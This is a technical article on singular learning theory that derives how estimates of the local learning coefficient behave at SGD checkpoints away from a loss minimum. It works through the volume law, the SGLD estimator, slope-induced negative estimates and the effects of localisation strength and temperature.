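# Learning Coefficients at SGD Checkpoints That Are Not Local Minima

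## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop around the end of the 1990s. It studies statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce exactly the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. Neural network researchers use a local version, the local learning coefficient (LLC), to measure how complex a network is at a particular setting of its weights. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but the estimation procedure runs at any weights, and this mismatch causes much of the trouble with LLC estimates on real networks.

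### Two losses, two kinds of model

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights w. Write p(x|w) for the probability that the network with weights w gives to a piece of data x. The population loss is the expected penalty on the true data distribution:

L(w) = −E[log p(x|w)]

The empirical loss is the average of the same penalty over the n training examples:

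L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w)

The cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models has this form, and so does squared error if the errors are treated as Gaussian noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, picks a small random batch of examples, moves the weights a short step downhill on that batch's loss, and repeats. SGD uses only L_n, but the geometry discussed below is that of L, which nobody can evaluate exactly outside synthetic problems.

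Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The matrix measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to a small change of the parameters in each direction, and it is positive definite when this response is nonzero in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular.

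Even a very simple model can be singular. Consider a network with two weights in a row, whose output is a·b·x, and suppose the true relation is y = 6x plus noise. Every point on the curve ab = 6 is then a perfect solution, including (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, 0.5), so moving along the curve doesn't change the loss. Degeneracy refers to directions like this, in which the loss stays constant or grows more slowly than quadratically. If the true relation is y = 0 instead, the perfect weights form the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, and the loss near that crossing is not shaped like a smooth bowl.

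### Counting almost-optimal weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's global definition to a single minimum; Lau and colleagues published the paper at the AISTATS conference in 2025. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a closed ball around it. Collect all the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε, and call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

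V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ = λ(w*) is the LLC and m is a positive whole number, the multiplicity. When m = 1 the law is a plain power, V(ε) ∝ ε^λ. There is also a reading in bits: halving an already small tolerance costs about λ extra bits to specify weights that still meet it.

For L = w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so the learning coefficient λ is 1. For L = w₁²·w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross whose area shrinks like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the area and the cross about 19%. Halving ε removes half of the disc's area but only about 15% of the cross's.

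Both values follow from rules that Watanabe (2022) lists in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* for losses built from separate sets of variables. Coefficients add when the losses add, and a product of losses takes the smallest coefficient. A single squared weight has λ = 1/2 and a single fourth power has λ = 1/4, so the bowl has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the cross has λ = min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4. The multiplicity m of a product is the number of factors tied for the smallest coefficient. For L = a²b², which is the two-weight network's loss (up to a constant) when the true relation is y = 0, both factors have coefficient 1/2, so m = 2 and the volume shrinks like √ε·(−log ε).

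In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the minimum is quadratic in every direction, and λ = d/2. The curvature affects the constant c but not the exponent λ, so sharp and wide quadratic minima have the same λ. This is the main difference between the LLC and older "flatness" measures. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, because the change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive bounds, and such a factor cannot alter the exponent. The volume V(ε) at a fixed tolerance ε may differ after the same change of coordinates.

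The definition first requires that no point in the ball has a lower population loss than w*. Otherwise, the set of weights with loss within ε of L(w*) does not shrink around the best weights as ε decreases.

The ball also has to be small enough. In the earlier example L = w₁²·w₂⁴, w₂ is about 1 near the minimum (0, 1), so the loss behaves like w₁² and λ = 1/2. A ball of radius greater than 1 also reaches the line w₂ = 0, near which the loss grows as the fourth power of w₂. The volume near that line dominates as ε shrinks, so the exponent for the large ball is 1/4, although no point in it has lower loss than (0, 1). Lau and colleagues therefore assume, when they connect λ to Bayesian statistics, that w* is at least as degenerate as every other minimiser in its ball.

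The remaining conditions are technical. The loss must be an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series), and the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others must have a second moment no larger than a constant times its mean. This last condition holds if some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

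### What λ does in Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution φ(w) over the weights and, after seeing the data, reweights it by how well each w fits. The resulting distribution is the posterior. How well a whole region B of weight space does, as opposed to a single point, is summed up in its free energy:

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

A low free energy means that much of the posterior sits in B. If B is the ball around a minimum w*, then for large n

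F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ(w*)·log n − (m−1)·log log n + terms that stay bounded

The logarithm in the formula comes from the volume law. The factor exp(−n·L_n) suppresses weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, so the integral is roughly exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times the volume at tolerance 1/n. That volume is about n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the logarithm of the integral gives the formula.

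For a regular model the second term is (d/2)·log n, the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard model selection formula. Singular learning theory replaces d/2, half the parameter count, with λ. With 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2, so increasing λ by 10 adds about 92 to the free energy. A minimum with the larger λ must therefore fit better by about 0.0092 per example to have the same free energy. With a million examples, the required advantage falls to about 0.00014. More data moves the posterior towards solutions that are more complex and more accurate.

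λ also sets the leading generalisation error. Watanabe's 2022 review gives the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on new data as

E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n + smaller terms

where w₀ is a best parameter and the relevant λ is the global one, the smallest of the local coefficients among the global minima. This is a theorem about predictions averaged over the whole posterior. A network that comes out of SGD is one point, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lists it as a central open question whether this geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

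### From the free energy to an estimator

Exact values of λ are known for only a few models. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived them for reduced-rank regression, and Aoyagi did so for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. For ordinary three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds. For larger networks, λ must be estimated. Lau and colleagues derive their estimator from the free energy formula by replacing, one at a time, the parts that cannot be computed.

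If F_n(B) were available, one could solve the formula for λ:

λ ≈ (F_n(B) − n·L_n(w*)) / log n

The learning coefficient is difficult to estimate because the hard boundary of the ball is awkward to enforce in millions of dimensions, and the integral is also difficult to compute.

To get rid of the boundary, Lau and colleagues put a Gaussian centred on w* in place of the ball. Weights far from w* stay possible and become very improbable. The distribution to sample from is the localised posterior:

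p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets the weight on the loss, and γ, the localisation strength, sets how strongly the Gaussian pulls towards w*. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy of the Gaussian version has the same form as before, with some coefficient in front of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient equals λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the proof and the exact conditions to later work. Some condition is needed because, if γ stays fixed while n grows, the loss term eventually overwhelms the pull and a deeper minimum elsewhere dominates the distribution.

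The integral goes away thanks to Watanabe's 2012 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2013. Consider the free energy at a general inverse temperature:

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The tempered free energy is zero at β = 0 and equals the ordinary free energy at β = 1. Its derivative is the posterior average of n·L_n(w) at that β. By the mean value theorem, this average equals the ordinary free energy at some β* between 0 and 1, and β* is unique because the average strictly decreases as β rises. Watanabe proved that β*·log n tends to 1 as n grows, so a single round of sampling at β = 1/log n can approximate the free energy without integrating the average over β.

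The same paper contains the expansion that makes the method work for λ in particular. For β proportional to 1/log n,

E[n·L_n(w)] = n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n·√(λ/(2β)) + bounded terms

where U_n is a random quantity with mean zero that depends on which training examples one happened to draw. Subtract n·L_n(w₀), multiply by β, and what is left is λ plus an error of about U_n·√(λβ/2). This is why the temperature has to be high (β small). At β = 1 the accidents of the training sample disturb the answer by an amount that does not shrink with more data, and they fade only as β goes to zero. They fade slowly. With a million examples β is about 0.072, and for λ = 100 the leading error has a standard deviation of up to about 1.9, assuming that the model can represent the truth.

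What remains is drawing samples. Exact methods need the gradient over the entire dataset at every step, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles SGD with noise. Starting at w*, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a minibatch and changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2)·(−nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ·(w* − w)) + Gaussian noise of variance η

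where η is the step size. The gradient pushes downhill, the γ term pulls back towards w*, and the noise keeps the sampler exploring instead of settling. After discarding an initial stretch, one averages the losses seen along the way. A step costs about as much as a step of SGD, and the price of the speed, as Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out, is the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling. *From Global to Local* (2025) goes further and argues that the existing proofs of SGLD's global convergence rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. Trust in the sampler therefore has to come from tests against known values.

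Put together, these steps give the estimator:

λ̂(w*) = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss when the weights are sampled from the localised posterior. A small rise means the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much.

### One case by hand

Take a single weight with loss L(w) = w⁴, and suppose there is enough data that L_n and L coincide. The minimum loss is zero, at w = 0. The weights with loss below ε fill the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2·ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

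Now the estimator, leaving out the pull for the moment (γ = 0). The posterior is proportional to exp(−nβw⁴), and λ̂ is the mean of nβw⁴. Substitute t = nβw⁴. Then w is proportional to t^(1/4), dw is proportional to t^(−3/4) dt, and the mean becomes

∫ t·t^(−3/4)·e^(−t) dt / ∫ t^(−3/4)·e^(−t) dt = Γ(5/4)/Γ(1/4) = 1/4

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Γ is the gamma function, which satisfies Γ(s+1) = s·Γ(s), so the last step is exact. Neither n nor β appears in the answer. The same substitution for L = w² gives Γ(3/2)/Γ(1/2) = 1/2, again the right value. Watanabe's general proof ends in this same ratio, Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ, after a change of coordinates from algebraic geometry has brought an arbitrary singular loss into a product of powers.

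Putting the pull back shows what γ does. For w⁴ with a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the estimate drops by about 0.0003, which nobody would notice. For a quadratic direction with curvature a, that is L = a·w²/2, the localised posterior is an exact Gaussian and the direction contributes

(1/2)·nβa / (nβa + γ)

A direction with high curvature contributes the full 1/2 to λ̂, and a perfectly flat one contributes nothing, which agrees with the theory. A direction contributes half the full amount, 1/4, when its curvature a equals γ/(nβ), which is about 0.000014 at these settings. Directions much flatter than that contribute almost nothing, although each would contribute 1/2 under the exact definition. So λ̂ can't distinguish very slightly curved directions from perfectly flat ones, and n, β and γ together set the curvature below which this happens.

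### An estimator without a minimum

Each step of the derivation assumes that w* is a local minimum. The volume law requires a ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w*, the free energy formula depends on the volume law, and subtracting L_n(w*) isolates λ only if L_n(w*) is the correct baseline. Lau and colleagues therefore begin the definition of their estimator by requiring that w* be a local minimum of L.

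The estimator can be computed even where that condition fails, because the loss at w*, the minibatch gradients and the pull towards w* exist at every point of weight space, including a random initialisation. Later papers often define the estimator more loosely. For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies it to transformers, defines it at "a parameter point w*". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is more careful, noting that interpreting the estimator as an approximation to the true LLC makes sense near a local minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different volume measure, partly to study networks far from any minimum without what it calls an "ad-hoc localizing term".

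In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked LLC estimates for the parts of a small language model throughout its training. They list as a limitation that the method's justification assumes a local minimum of the population loss. They write that there is no clear way to check this in practice, and that it is unlikely to hold during training, when they typically make their estimates. At a checkpoint partway down a slope, every ball around w*, however small, contains weights with lower loss. λ(w*) is therefore undefined there, but the estimator λ̂(w*) still returns a number, which is occasionally negative.

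## What a slope does to the definition and to the estimate

We can drop the LLC's requirement of a minimum and calculate the volume or the free energy on a slope. Both calculations are short, but they give constants that would be the same for any other network of the same size.

### The volume law without a minimum

Suppose the gradient g at w* is nonzero. Then the loss is almost linear close to w*. It rises at rate |g| along g, falls at the same rate along −g, and is flat to first order in every direction perpendicular to g.

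Lau and colleagues count the weights for which L(w) − L(w*) is less than ε. Wang and colleagues, who define the LLC for a chosen part of a network, count the weights for which |L(w) − L(w*)| is less than ε. At a minimum both rules select the same set, because no loss in the ball is below L(w*), and Wang and colleagues require this of their ball. On a slope, only the first rule includes weights whose loss is below L(w*) by ε or more.

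With the absolute value, the set is a flat slab through w* of thickness 2ε/|g|, so V(ε) ∝ ε and the exponent is 1. A steeper slope makes the slab thinner but changes only the constant factor. Without the absolute value, the set includes the whole downhill side of the ball. As ε shrinks, its volume approaches about half the volume of the ball, so the exponent is 0. Both results hold at every checkpoint where the gradient is not zero, regardless of how many weights the network has.

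The free energy gives a number that looks more informative. Put a ball of radius r around w*, and let the loss be exactly linear inside it and n large enough that L_n and L coincide. Most of the posterior weight piles up near the lowest point of the ball, where the loss is L(w*) − |g|r. At a distance s back into the ball from that point, the loss is higher by |g|s, and the slice through the ball is itself a ball with one dimension fewer and a radius of about √(2rs). Its volume is proportional to s^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of weights. The integral over the whole ball is therefore exp(−n(L(w*) − |g|r)) times a factor proportional to

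∫ e^(−n|g|s)·s^((d−1)/2) ds ∝ (n|g|)^(−(d+1)/2)

and taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n = n·L(w*) − n|g|r + ((d+1)/2)·log n + bounded terms

The coefficient of log n is (d+1)/2. The largest coefficient a minimum can have is d/2, at a regular minimum, so on this reading a plain slope would be more complex than any minimum. The coefficient comes from the factor s^((d−1)/2), which describes how a ball narrows towards its edge. If the ball is replaced by a cube with one face perpendicular to the gradient, the slices no longer narrow and the coefficient drops to 1, even though the network is the same. If the cube is tilted so that its lowest point is a corner, the coefficient becomes d.

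The term −n|g|r distorts the estimate of λ more than the coefficient does. To get λ from the free energy, one subtracts n·L(w*) and divides by log n. With n = 10⁶, |g| = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this term contributes −1,000/13.8, or about −72, and doubling the radius of the ball makes it about −145.

A zero gradient doesn't help unless the point is a minimum. At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so the one-sided volume again tends to a constant. The two-sided exponent is at most 1, because a surface on which the loss equals L(w*) must separate nearby weights with higher loss from those with lower loss. This surface has one dimension fewer than the weight space. Since the loss changes at a bounded rate, the two-sided set contains all weights within a distance proportional to ε of the surface, so V(ε) cannot shrink faster than ε.

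The loss w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀², for example, has λ = 50 at the origin. Changing the last plus sign to a minus lowers the two-sided exponent to 1, although 99 of the 100 directions still curve upwards.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

The estimator needs no ball, so it fails in a different way. The simplest loss that shows how has both a slope and a curvature. Let x be the displacement from w*, measured along axes that separate the curvatures:

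L(w* + x) = L(w*) + Σ (g_i·x_i + ½·h_i·x_i²)

Here g_i is the gradient and h_i the curvature along direction i. Suppose again that L_n and L coincide. The localised posterior, the distribution from which the estimator samples, then splits into a separate Gaussian for each direction, with

mean = −nβg_i/(nβh_i + γ) and variance = 1/(nβh_i + γ)

This requires nβh_i + γ to be positive. The mean shows that the samples centre on a point downhill from w*. Along direction i, the average rise in loss is g_i times the mean, plus ½h_i times the sum of the variance and the squared mean. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

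λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) − (nβ)² Σ g_i²·(½nβh_i + γ)/(nβh_i + γ)²

At a minimum, the estimator returns only the curvature term, the part without g_i, and each well-curved direction adds close to 1/2. The slope term, the part with g_i², lowers the estimate whenever the curvatures are zero or positive. Cai (2026) derives an equivalent formula in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, writing t for nβ and using a localisation radius of 1/√γ.

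If the pull is weak, so that γ is much smaller than every nβh_i, the slope term reduces to nβ·Σ g_i²/(2h_i). A parabola with curvature h has gradient g at a height of g²/(2h) above its lowest point. The sum is therefore the excess loss, the height of w* above the nearby minimum, and

λ̂(w*) ≈ λ̂(minimum) − nβ·(excess loss)

In a single direction with h = 1 and g = 0.01, the base point is 0.01 away from the minimum and its excess loss is 0.00005. With a million training examples and β = 1/log n, nβ ≈ 72,382. At γ = 1 the estimate is 0.50 − 3.62 = −3.12, but the correct value is 0.5.

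The relation between the estimate and the excess loss also holds when the loss is not quadratic. If the pull is negligible and the sampler runs for enough steps, it visits the same weights wherever in the basin it starts. E[L_n] is then the same for every base point, and only the subtracted baseline L_n(w*) changes. At these settings, an excess loss of 0.000014 lowers the estimate by 1, and one of 0.01, which would hardly show on a training curve, lowers it by 724.

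Distance from the minimum is also a poor guide to the error in the estimate, because the same displacement shifts the estimate much less along a degenerate direction than along a stiff one. With the base point at w* = 0.02 and again a million examples, the loss L = w² has an excess loss of 0.0004 and an estimate of about −28.5, against a true value of 0.5. For L = w⁴, the excess loss is only 0.00000016 and the estimate is about 0.24, against a true value of 0.25. The samples for w² have a standard deviation of 0.0026, so the base point lies more than seven standard deviations out. The samples for w⁴ spread over about 0.035, so the base point is well inside their range. For w⁴, the base point would have to be about 0.14 from the minimum to shift the estimate as much as it does for w².

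The empirical loss L_n matters here because both the sampler and the baseline use it. Even the exact minimum of the population loss sits on a slight slope of L_n. In a regular model that can represent the truth, the empirical loss at that minimum exceeds the lowest empirical loss by d/(2n) on average. The estimate is then too low by β·d/2, which is about 7% of λ for a million examples. This is a useful yardstick because the theory treats a shift of this size as negligible in the limit of large n.

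### Where negative estimates come from

The estimator's formula makes λ̂ negative exactly when the samples have a lower average loss than the base point. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, saved a checkpoint after each of 100 epochs (passes through the data), and sampled around the checkpoints with nβ = 10,000. The average estimate was −3,161 after epoch 1, turned positive between epochs 8 and 9, and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100.

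The estimate of −3,161 at epoch 1 follows from the losses. The checkpoint's training loss was 0.793, and at nβ = 10,000 the estimate means that the samples' average loss was 0.316 lower, or about 0.477. Cai also recomputed the estimates using the lowest loss that the sampler met around the final checkpoint, about 0.045, as the baseline. The same samples from epoch 1 then gave +4,322. The two estimates differ by about 7,480, which is 10,000 times the difference between the baselines.

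Neither number is an LLC. The checkpoint's own loss is too high a baseline because the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. The final loss is too low because the pull kept the samples near the epoch 1 weights, and they never got near a loss of 0.045. λ̂ would have its theoretical meaning only if the samples had settled around the minimum whose loss is the baseline. Cai therefore treats the checkpoint-anchored number away from a minimum as a finite-scale response that depends on nβ and γ, not as an estimate of the LLC.

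*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) states that the estimate is strictly positive because w* is a local minimum of L_n. This holds if the samples stay in a region where w* has the lowest loss, but the Gaussian pull does not strictly confine them to one. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates when w* is not near a local minimum, and also when w* is a local minimum but the sampler moves into a region of lower loss.

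A chain that leaves a local minimum has crossed into a different basin, and better sampler settings may prevent that. On a slope, the negative estimate is the correct value for the distribution that the formula specifies, so more accurate sampling doesn't remove it. A short chain can hide the problem because it starts at w* and its losses stay close to the baseline until it has had time to move downhill. The estimate then falls as the chain gets longer.

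In their experiments with the image network ResNet18, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand. They say that such cases were rare enough to leave the curves unchanged apart from wider error bars. Removing diverged chains is reasonable. But excess loss can also lower an estimate without making it negative, and removing only the negative estimates leaves those checkpoints in. If the network in the quadratic example had 1,000 directions with h = 1, and the gradient were 0.01 along one of them, the estimate would be 496.4 instead of 500. With an excess loss of 0.005, it would be about 138, which is still positive but wrong by a factor of more than three.

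### What a stronger pull does

An obvious response is to raise γ and keep the samples from sliding downhill. For the single direction with h = 1, g = 0.01 and nβ ≈ 72,382, the formula gives:

| γ | Curvature term | Slope term | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −3.619 | −3.12 |
| 10⁵ | 0.210 | −2.401 | −2.19 |
| 10⁷ | 0.0036 | −0.0518 | −0.048 |

As the pull γ gets stronger, the estimate approaches zero because both terms shrink, but the curvature term, which is the part we want, shrinks faster. The slope term is 7.2 times as large as the curvature term at γ = 1 and 14.4 times as large at γ = 10⁷. In general, this ratio, which is the relative error, rises from nβg²/h under a weak pull to twice that under a strong one.

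When γ is much larger than every nβh_i, the formula simplifies to

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ)·(½·tr(H) − nβ·|g|²)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. The sign now depends on whether ½·tr(H) exceeds nβ·|g|². In the example, ½·tr(H) is 0.5 and nβ·|g|² is 7.2, so the estimate is negative. With 1,000 such directions and the same gradient, ½·tr(H) is 500 and the estimate is positive. At γ = 10⁷ it is about 3.5, where the true value is 500.

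A positive and stable number under a strong pull is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoint is near a minimum. In the strong-pull limit, the number is half the trace of the Hessian, up to a scale factor and a correction for the slope. Lau and colleagues discuss a related quantity when they compare the LLC with older flatness measures. It is the average rise in loss, about ½σ²·tr(H), when weights are sampled from a fixed Gaussian of variance σ² around w*. A very strong pull turns the localised posterior into such a Gaussian, with σ² = 1/γ. The estimator then measures flatness, which, unlike the LLC, changes when the weights are rescaled.

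Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss, and recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains. Whether a given γ is large depends on nβ, because the pull has to be compared with nβh_i. Furman and Lau write the pull in the localised posterior as γ|w − w*|², without the factor ½ that most papers use, so the same γ in two papers may describe pulls that differ by a factor of two.

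The pull can have a large effect at published settings. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports γ = 300 and a reduced nβ of about 21.7 for a one-layer language model. At these values, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.034 to the curvature term instead of the full 0.5, and a direction needs a curvature of about 14 to contribute 0.25.

The same paper offers some evidence that its estimates had not turned into a Hessian trace. For a transformer trained on linear regression problems, with settings that give the pull and the loss equal weight (γ = nβ), the trace of the Hessian and the LLC estimate rose together early in training. From about step 20,000, the trace fell while the estimate kept rising. The quadratic formula allows this because, at γ = nβ, directions with curvature 100 and 1,000 each contribute almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate.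 The stiffest directions can therefore dominate the trace without dominating the estimate.

In Cai's networks, the choice of γ strongly affected how much the checkpoint-anchored estimate changed during training. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rose by 48 at the narrowest localisation radius and by 417 at a radius eight times as wide, where γ is 64 times smaller. It rose in all 20 combinations of network and radius. Cai kept the sampler's step size fixed in this comparison, so part of the difference between radii may come from the sampler and not from the distribution.

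Without any upward curvature, the pull is all that holds the samples back. For an exactly linear loss the formula reduces to

λ̂ = −(nβ)²·|g|²/γ

With |g| = 0.01, γ = 1 and nβ ≈ 72,382, this is about −524,000, and the samples centre on a point 724 units from w*. No real loss stays linear over that distance, so the actual estimate depends on where the loss stops falling. Cai points out that estimating λ from the variance of the sampled losses instead of their mean removes the baseline but not the effect of the slope, which now contributes +(nβ)²·|g|²/γ.

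Downward curvature, as at a saddle, is even harder to control. The Gaussian exists only if γ exceeds nβ|h| for the most negative curvature h. With a curvature of −0.001 and nβ ≈ 72,382, γ must exceed 72.4. At γ = 100, this one direction contributes −1.31 to the estimate, although the gradient is zero. Below the threshold, the quadratic formula gives no estimate, and a real chain moves away until the loss curves upwards again.

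### What a lower nβ does

At a weak pull, the slope term is nβ times the excess loss, so lowering nβ shrinks it, while the curvature term of a well-curved direction stays near 1/2 whatever nβ is. In the example with h = 1, g = 0.01 and γ = 1, the estimate rises from −3.12 at nβ = 72,382 to 0.00 at nβ = 10,000, 0.45 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.49 at nβ = 100. Lowering nβ further to 21.7 doesn't help. The estimate falls to 0.48, because a pull of γ = 1 is no longer negligible next to nβh.

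Researchers have lowered nβ mainly to make sampling easier. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* explains that with nβ = n/log n, a larger dataset requires a smaller step size, until the gradient term dominates the injected noise and the chains need larger batches and more steps. The paper replaces n with the batch size m and uses nβ = m/log m. For a batch of 100, nβ is 21.7, about 3,300 times lower than at Watanabe's temperature with a million examples. An excess loss of 0.01 then shifts the estimate by 0.2 instead of 724. This is a large part of why estimates in the middle of training can look stable and positive.

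Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that Watanabe's expansion requires only that β be proportional to 1/log n, so the estimator still recovers λ for large n at other multiples of 1/log n. The rule nβ = m/log m fails this condition if the batch size m stays fixed while the dataset grows, because β·log n then goes to zero.

The samples typically have a loss within a few multiples of λ/(nβ) of the minimum, so a larger nβ measures the bottom of the basin at a finer scale. Consider L = w⁴ + 0.01·w². The quadratic part dominates close enough to zero, so the true λ is 1/2. With no pull, the estimate at nβ = 72,382 is 0.44, which is not far off. At nβ = 21.7 it is 0.26, almost the value for w⁴ alone, because the samples spread so widely that the small quadratic part hardly affects them. Both estimates are accurate averages, but they describe the same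 minimum at different scales. Estimates made at different nβ are therefore not comparable, even at a perfect minimum.

A lower nβ also lets the samples spread further. Along a direction of curvature 1, their standard deviation is 0.0037 at nβ = 72,382 and, with no pull, 0.21 at nβ = 21.7. At the larger spread they may well leave the neighbourhood that the estimate is supposed to describe. Raising γ keeps them closer, but it also reduces the contribution of weakly curved directions. The curvature at which a direction contributes half its full amount is a million times higher at γ = 300 and nβ = 21.7 than at γ = 1 and nβ = 72,382.

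Chen and Murfet think the coarser resolution is part of why the method works. They break down a distribution over text sequences into patterns of decreasing strength, which they call modes, and prove under certain assumptions that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. In their account, the estimate describes the loss landscape for a simplified data distribution that contains only the stronger modes, and the inverse temperature sets the level of detail. This would explain how a checkpoint that is not a strict minimum of the population loss can still give a reliable estimate, because it may lie close to a minimum of the simplified loss.

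The argument is most convincing late in training, when most of the patterns the network hasn't learned are weak. An early checkpoint that still lacks some strong patterns is on a slope of the simplified loss as well as the full loss. A low nβ then shrinks the slope term but doesn't make the checkpoint a minimum of either loss.

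## Judging how far a checkpoint is from a minimum

The error in an LLC estimate depends mostly on the checkpoint's excess loss. Training logs don't contain the loss at the minimum, so a researcher has to measure the excess loss. The tests described below can show that a checkpoint is not a minimum and roughly how much that matters, but they can't prove that it is a minimum of the population loss.

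### Why SGD stops short

Training often ends before reaching a minimum. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, so the distance takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fall by a factor of e. For η = 0.1 and h = 0.0001, that is 100,000 steps. Such a direction still contributes 0.44 of a possible 0.5 to the estimated learning coefficient with a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1. Large language models are especially likely to stop short of a minimum, since many of them are trained on each piece of text only once.

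Longer training doesn't remove the noise in the minibatch gradients. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hw², and each minibatch gradient is hw plus random noise of variance σ². SGD then never settles at w = 0. It reaches a balance in which the noise pushes the weight out as fast as the gradient pulls it back, with an average excess loss of

ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)) ≈ ησ²/4 for small ηh

The curvature cancels in this approximation. Summed over all directions, the noise floor is η/4 times the total variance of the minibatch gradient, where η is the learning rate. This variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size therefore halves the floor, as long as the curvature and the noise per example stay the same.

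In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet101, a large image classifier, on ImageNet at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Smaller learning rates led to larger and noisier gradients and to greater sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction.

Sharpness matters because the learning rate η can be too large for the curvature h. If h exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, so each step jumps across the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. For example, the loss 20w₁² + w₂² has sharpness 40. Gradient descent converges with η = 2/41, where the factor for w₁ is −0.95, and diverges with η = 2/39, where it is −1.05. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove more generally in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that, under mild conditions and from almost every starting point,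 gradient descent can't converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Neural networks usually don't diverge in this situation. Their loss grows more slowly than a quadratic farther out, so the weights keep bouncing instead. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes a transformer trained by gradient descent on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The transformer's loss fell steadily until the sharpness first crossed 2/η, then moved up and down.

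Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, looked for the same bouncing in ordinary minibatch training. After each step they computed the gradient on a fresh batch and checked whether the loss was now rising in the direction the optimiser had just moved. In almost all of their deep learning experiments it was rising on average, although the training loss fell over the run. The exception was the language model GPT-2 trained on the Pile text collection, and that result reversed when they shuffled the data.

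With weight decay, training minimises L_n + α|w|² rather than L_n, and at a stationary point of that sum the gradient of L_n is −2αw. For plain SGD, the weight decay coefficient in the update rule is 2α. Tran and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0005 on CIFAR-10 (a set of 50,000 small training images), which for a weight vector of length 50 gives a gradient of norm 0.025. The effect on the learning coefficient estimate depends on the curvature. At n = 50,000, a weight of size 1 along a direction of curvature 0.01 lowers the estimate by only 0.06, but ten thousand such directions lower it by almost 600.

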